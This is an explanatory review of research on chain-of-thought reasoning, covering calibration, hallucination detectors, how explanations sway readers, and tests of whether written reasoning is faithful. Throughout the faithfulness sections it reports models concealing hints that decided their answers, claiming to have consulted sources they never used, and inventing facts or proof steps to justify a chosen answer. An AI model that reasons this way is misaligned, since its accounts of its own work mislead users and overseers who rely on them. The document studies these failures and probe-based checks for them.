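Bad reasoning can still raise a model's confidence in its answer. In one example, a model had to pick which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, and then chose bradycardia anyway. The choice was correct but contradicted the reasoning. The model still gave it a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning first.

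### When reasoning improves stated confidence

Reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more accurate, at least in models trained to reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions on six sets of questions. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

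On trivia questions, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right 71.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.129. A reasoning version was right 72.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.042. The ordinary model put more than 80% of its answers in two of the top confidence levels, centred on 85% and 95%. Greater accuracy can't explain all of the gains in calibration, because GLM-Z1, another reasoning model, was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on one set of questions despite being seven points less accurate.

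Yoon and colleagues also interrupted chains of thought partway and asked for an answer. In one case, the model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, each time, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while ordinary models did not improve and sometimes got worse. Removing the parts in which a model explored alternatives or changed its approach made its calibration worse.

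These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues, who tested ordinary models and measured token probabilities. A chain of thought makes an answer look more certain if it only builds a case for that answer, but considering alternatives gives the model some reason to state lower confidence. Yoon and colleagues also told their models to reason about their confidence, and some rarely did so until the researchers forced them to. Users therefore can't assume that a reasoning model does this by default.

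Longer reasoning made calibration worse in another test. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how confident experts were in statements about climate science. Its overestimate grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% when it could reason for up to 384 tokens. However, the model was estimating experts' confidence, not the chance that its own answer was right.

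Training can target the problem directly. With the method in *CALIBER* (2026), a model states its confidence before and after reasoning. After training, its confidence rises more on questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

### Weaker signals for hallucination detectors

Many hallucination detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, so reasoning that hides uncertainty can make them less useful. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested eight detectors on four models and four sets of questions and summaries. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the detector worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in 440 of 768 combinations (57%).

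That is a modest majority, since about half would get worse by chance if reasoning had no effect. Results varied by detector, each tested in 96 combinations. EigenScore, which measures agreement among samples, got worse in 48. The version of *SelfCheckGPT* in which a model judges whether other samples support a claim got worse in 68, so sampling several answers doesn't protect every method. A detector based on the model's attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the next, got worse in 41.

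In one example, a model had to name the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With step-by-step reasoning, it gave a wrong answer and claimed to be relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, which it had not consulted. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still gave some sign of the error, because the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in three of 15 samples in one test and one of 20 in another.

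Some of the loss in the ability to detect errors may be a side effect of better answers. On MMLU, reasoning raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4%, but the chance that a random right answer had a higher token probability than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 64%. If reasoning removes the errors that are easiest to spot, the remaining ones will be harder to detect even if the model overstates its confidence no more than before.

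### How explanations affect readers

People usually see only a model's text, not its probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. They generally overestimated that chance. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

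Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's answers when the explanation began with wording that matched the model's confidence, such as an expression of doubt when confidence was low. They measured that confidence before the model wrote its explanation, so the explanation could not inflate it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions after seeing a model's answer to each, which was right half the time. The questions came from a set of 12 that most people get wrong. The last column averages participants' accuracy when the model was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

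| What readers saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Readers' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Explanations made readers more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit. Readers opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but Fan and colleagues found that real systems often cite sources that don't support the claim, so sources may help less in practice.

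Readers also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions than when they were consistent. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. A valid argument from an invented premise has no such contradiction for readers to notice.

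### Arguments for and against

Showing readers the case against an answer may also help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave five groups of 25 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each person judged eight answers.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
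|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

The paper concludes that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its figures don't support that, because readers accepted wrong answers equally often with and without the chain. The evidence for two-sided arguments is better but not strong. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the seven-point difference from showing the answer alone could be due to chance. Readers were also no more accurate overall with two-sided arguments than with the full chain (60.4% for both).

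Readers' feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged only 55.8% correctly in the first case, compared with 66.7% in the second.

### Tone and missing steps

Confident wording can make people check less carefully. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture of a social situation with a model's moral judgment and reasoning. In most cases, the reasoning contained a planted flaw. Readers reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone did not clearly affect how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the model.

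Readers noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations. The explanations concerned moral judgments rather than factual questions, and readers could compare an invented detail with the picture in front of them. Someone reading about an unfamiliar town's railway would have nothing to check such a detail against.

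Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. Models had the same difficulty detecting them as people did. Prompting a model to look for missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the model also flagged half of the sound explanations as flawed.

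## Can written reasoning justify an answer the model had already chosen?

A model can write reasoning that justifies an answer it had already chosen. For example, a hint in the prompt can decide the answer, and the model may then write plausible steps towards it without mentioning the hint. Models sometimes do the same without a hint, although reasoning models generally do it less. Such reasoning can make a hallucination look carefully reasoned, and a model that reviews the text may find nothing wrong with it.

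### Faithful reasoning can be wrong

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It is post-hoc if the model writes it to support an answer it had already chosen. Faithful and unfaithful chains of thought both occur with right answers and with wrong ones. The examples below are about the Tolsby bridge, which opened in 1887.

| Reasoning | Answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
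| Faithful | Right | The model recalls that work began in 1884 and took three years, and adds the two | 605 |
| Faithful | Wrong | The model misremembers the work as taking five years, and gets 1889 | 189 |
| Unfaithful | Right | The model copies 1887 from the user's guess, then claims to have worked it out | 185 |
| Unfaithful | Wrong | The model copies 1884 from the user's guess, then describes an opening ceremony that year | 204 |

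In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled chains of thought from four models. They judged the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. Of the 204 cases that were both wrong and unfaithful, 123 were on questions about common misconceptions or biology. On logic puzzles, models often made mistakes that were plainly visible in their reasoning.

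The annotators could not see inside the models, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Those signs also make an argument look weak, so the annotators may have been more likely to label reasoning "unfaithful" when the answer was wrong.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness more strictly in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should actually come from the stated steps, and the steps should leave out no important cause. They also look for sound logic, but accept that a faithful account of bad reasoning will include its flaws. Each test below checks only part of this definition.

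### Planting a hint

In one common test, the model answers a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

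In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and checked whether reasoning models that adopted it acknowledged the suggestion. Barez and colleagues give the acknowledgment rates as about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Those rates are low, but ordinary models can do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used a black square to mark the right option in several easy example questions, then a possibly wrong option in the real one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the ordinary models, mentioned the square in 3% of the cases where the square influenced its answer. Among three reasoning models, the rate was 17% for one from Qwen, 25% for DeepSeek's and 35% for Gemini.

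How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint is right. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has a discrepancy to explain. A helpful hint agrees with what the model could work out for itself, so failing to mention it is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

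A 2026 repeat of Anthropic's test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, found the same pattern. Every model adopted some wrong hints and mentioned hints more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The GPT-5.6 models adopted wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, many of the newest models show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a mention that was in the full reasoning.

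In the repeat, DeepSeek-R1 adopted fewer wrong hints than in the 2025 test and acknowledged more of them. Some of the difference probably came from the model used to judge the reasoning, since an older judge gave a result close to the original. Exact percentages from hint tests are therefore less reliable than the finding that models often leave hints out of their written reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test mistakes incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. Every chain of thought leaves something out, because a few sentences cannot describe everything a model computes. They tested Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models on multi-step questions. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models.

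The objection is a reasonable defense of the steps, which may have affected the answer even though the hint did too, but it gives less reason to trust the answer itself. Barez and colleagues agree that a faithful chain need not describe every computation, but a hint that changes the answer is more than a minor detail. Someone deciding whether to believe that the bridge opened in 1884 needs to know that the date came from a user's guess.

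### Cutting short and corrupting the steps

Experimenters can also test directly whether the reasoning steps affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought short after every sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. In another test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same wherever they cut the chain or insert a mistake, the model probably chose it without relying on the reasoning.

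The first two columns below give roughly the chance that a cut or a mistake at a random point changed the answer.

| | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
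| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model's answers depended most on its reasoning in algebra, where it did badly without reasoning. In school science, it got nearly all the answers right without reasoning, and adding the steps changed almost none of them. In logic, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. In a separate test on addition, larger models relied less on the written steps, and all models relied less on them when the sums were easier. Reasoning seems to be more faithful when the model can't do the task without it, so asking a strong model to explain an easy answer is a poor way to find out how it reached that answer.

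Corruption tests can also count good behaviour as unfaithful. Suppose an experimenter inserts a false step into the sum 264 + 964 and the model still answers 1,228. The answer is right, but it does not follow from the written steps. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, note that a model that can work out the right answer must either give a wrong one or ignore its own written reasoning. A model could avoid this choice by pointing out the mistake, but the experiments with planted errors showed that models often correct an error without mentioning it.

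An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because a model may produce an answer immediately and still give its real grounds for it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they held a strong prior belief about it. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where their beliefs were weak.

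The corruption test works best when each step of the reasoning depends on the one before. Shen and colleagues compared the test's results with their annotators' labels, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over the four models, the test beat random guessing by about 27 points in algebra, 11 on misconceptions and only 4 in biology. On factual questions, the inserted mistake often falls in a step that the answer didn't depend on, so the test is weakest on the kind of question where models hallucinate most.

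Some of the computation that helps a model answer may not appear in its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this, because rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy. However, filler text did help the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash in tests by Gekhman and colleagues.

### Contradictions without a hint

Planted hints and inserted mistakes are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for post-hoc reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as the release dates of two films. The second question in each pair swapped the two things, so the right answer to one was yes and to the other no. They asked 15 models each question ten times.

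One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. In a larger sample, it gave that wrong answer 63% of the time. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the hemisphere argument implies that the answer to the second question is yes.

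Random mistakes would also produce some contradictions, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to tend towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and its wrong answers had to match that tendency.

| | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
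|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04 |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834. These rates are far lower than the hint tests would suggest, partly because a hint gives the model a reason to prefer one option, whereas an ordinary question usually doesn't. The conditions are also strict, and a model that is wrong in the same way on both questions passes.

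Many of the unfaithful pairs involved hallucinations. A model might give a film one release date in its first answer and a different one in its second, with each date supporting the answer it leaned towards. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, a typical model changed the facts but not the argument.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for those cases. Rewording a question may lead a model to recall a different date, and the wrong date may then produce the wrong answer. In that case the reasoning would be faithful, though false. Different recall can't explain the roughly 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, as with the river, so those pairs are better evidence.

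Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share of unfaithful pairs rose slightly when it was allowed to reason for longer. Raising its limit from 1,024 to 64,000 reasoning tokens cut the share of questions it declined to answer at least once in ten tries from 27.1% to 6.5%. On some questions, it used the extra tokens to make up reasons for a yes or a no. Zhao and colleagues also found that when models reasoned for longer, they abstained less and gave more false answers.

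Written reasoning can have a similar fault even when the answer is right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, was asked for which values of n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. It correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But it had tried just one set of numbers for n = 2, found that they failed, and then claimed that a careful examination ruled out every larger n, without showing one. The answer must have come from something other than the written reasoning, perhaps memory or a lucky guess.

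### Reading the answer before the reasoning

In all of these tests, researchers infer what happened inside a model from what it wrote. They can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined a model's answer to a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the model wrote a multi-step calculation that ended at 4. The researchers traced which internal features influenced which others and found that the model had worked backwards. It wrote that a cosine was 0.8 because 4/5 is 0.8, and that value would lead to 4. In the written calculation, the 0.8 comes first and the 4 appears to follow from it.

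Cox and colleagues tested whether such early commitment is common when the prompt contains no suggestion. They used five ordinary models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each, they took the activations at the last token before the reasoning began and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer:

1. They averaged the activations for 500 training questions, separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no".
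2. They subtracted the second average from the first, which gives a direction w from "no" to "yes".
3. For each new question, they measured how closely the model's activations pointed in that direction.

The probe score below is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All figures are averages of the paper's results for the five models.

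| | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms in historical statements | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.996 |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.996 |
| Plausible statements about sport | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.748 |

For the first two tasks, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning barely affected accuracy. The probe scored lowest on logical deduction, which fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely on their reasoning steps when they need them. The sport task fits that finding less well, because reasoning raised accuracy by nine points even though the probe could usually predict the answer in advance. The models may have held useful information that they did not use when they had to answer immediately.

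Even when a model's answer is predictable, written reasoning can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of right answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models did not need the reasoning for most of those answers. But when the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its right answers about anachronisms.

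### Pushing a model towards a false answer

To find out whether the direction w affects the answer or merely predicts it, Cox and colleagues changed the activations while the model was writing. At each token they replaced the activations x with

x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They applied this to questions the model had answered correctly, so a successful push produced a false answer. Pushing along w changed more answers than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction.

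In one case, the model had to say whether a sentence about Lionel Messi and basketball was plausible. When nothing pushed it towards an answer, it wrote a true statement about Messi and correctly answered no. When it was pushed towards yes, it made up the claim that Messi is a basketball player and concluded from this that the sentence was plausible.

In other cases the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. A careful reader could spot this kind of error without looking anything up. As the push grew stronger, more chains of reasoning combined false facts with bad logic, probably because the push was damaging the model's ability to reason.

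Cox and colleagues point out a weakness in their experiment. They kept pushing the model until it had given its answer, so they may have influenced its final choice directly. This could explain the cases where the model stated true facts and then drew a false conclusion. It is a poorer explanation of the invented facts, which came before the answer and supported it.

It also covers only small models under artificial pressure, so it doesn't show how often a false belief leads a model to invent facts in normal use. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on one reasoning model, they could partly predict its answers but rarely change them.

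Other evidence from inside models is mixed. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied five small open-weight models on questions they answered the same way with and without reasoning. They used a tool that breaks activations into simpler features to find the features active in both cases. Removing these shared features made the model's answer much less probable, while removing random other features had little effect. So the reasoning and the direct answer depended on some of the same features, as they should if the reasoning is faithful. But the chain of thought did not always mention the important ones.

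By this measure, larger models in the same family were more faithful, the opposite of Lanham and colleagues' result. But the measures differ, and a large model may reach an answer without its written steps and still base those steps on the information it used to reach the answer.

### Why a review may endorse the reasoning

A self-review usually works from the text of the first answer. If a hint or a tendency to answer "no" decided that answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the reviewer can't find that influence in the text, which lists reasons and a conclusion that follows from them.

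Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, measured how well a model's chain of thought reveals whether it followed a hint. They gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without hints, and kept the chains of thought that did not mention the hint. A model that gave the hinted answer might have followed the hint, or it might have given that answer anyway. The researchers used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to distinguish these cases from the whole chain of thought, and probes to distinguish them from the answering model's activations.

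A probe applied to the model's activations before it had written anything predicted whether it would follow the hint. It did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which read the complete chain. A probe applied at the end did better. Part of this advantage may come from training, because the probes had learned from thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5 nano had not. A stronger model reading the chain might also do better than GPT-5 nano. Still, the activations held evidence that GPT-5 nano could not get from the text.

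The most effective hint in that experiment closely resembled a self-review. The researchers put an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it, then asked the model to explain its reasoning. Models switched to the suggested answer more often after this hint than after an expert's opinion. A review prompt also shows the model an answer as its own, but it usually asks the model to find mistakes rather than explain the answer.

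Self-review is more likely to catch bad logic than invented facts. Arcuschin and colleagues found unjustified leaps in DeepSeek-R1's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When shown their own leaps in separate conversations, the models identified them as clearly illogical. A model can detect such a leap from the written solution, but spotting an invented fact depends on its memory.

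For this reason, Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using a chain of thought to reject answers rather than to certify them. A visible flaw is a reason to doubt an answer, but finding none is weak evidence that the answer is right. This is particularly true when software generates thousands of solutions and picks the most convincing, since that may favour wrong answers that are well argued.

Telling a model to disregard its answer may not help while the answer is still in the prompt. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning to connect the two, as developers do to create training examples. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end kept the answer's words out of the reasoning, but the reasoning depended on the answer more than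 it did without that instruction. They measured this dependence by how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it. They did not test self-review, but the result favours removing the first answer from the prompt, as Chain-of-Verification does with its draft.

Asking the question the other way round is another check that does not rely on the written reasoning. One extra question would reveal that Gemini's two answers about the river and the salt flat contradict each other, even though each chain of thought might pass a review. Like repeated sampling, this check would miss an error that the model makes consistently.
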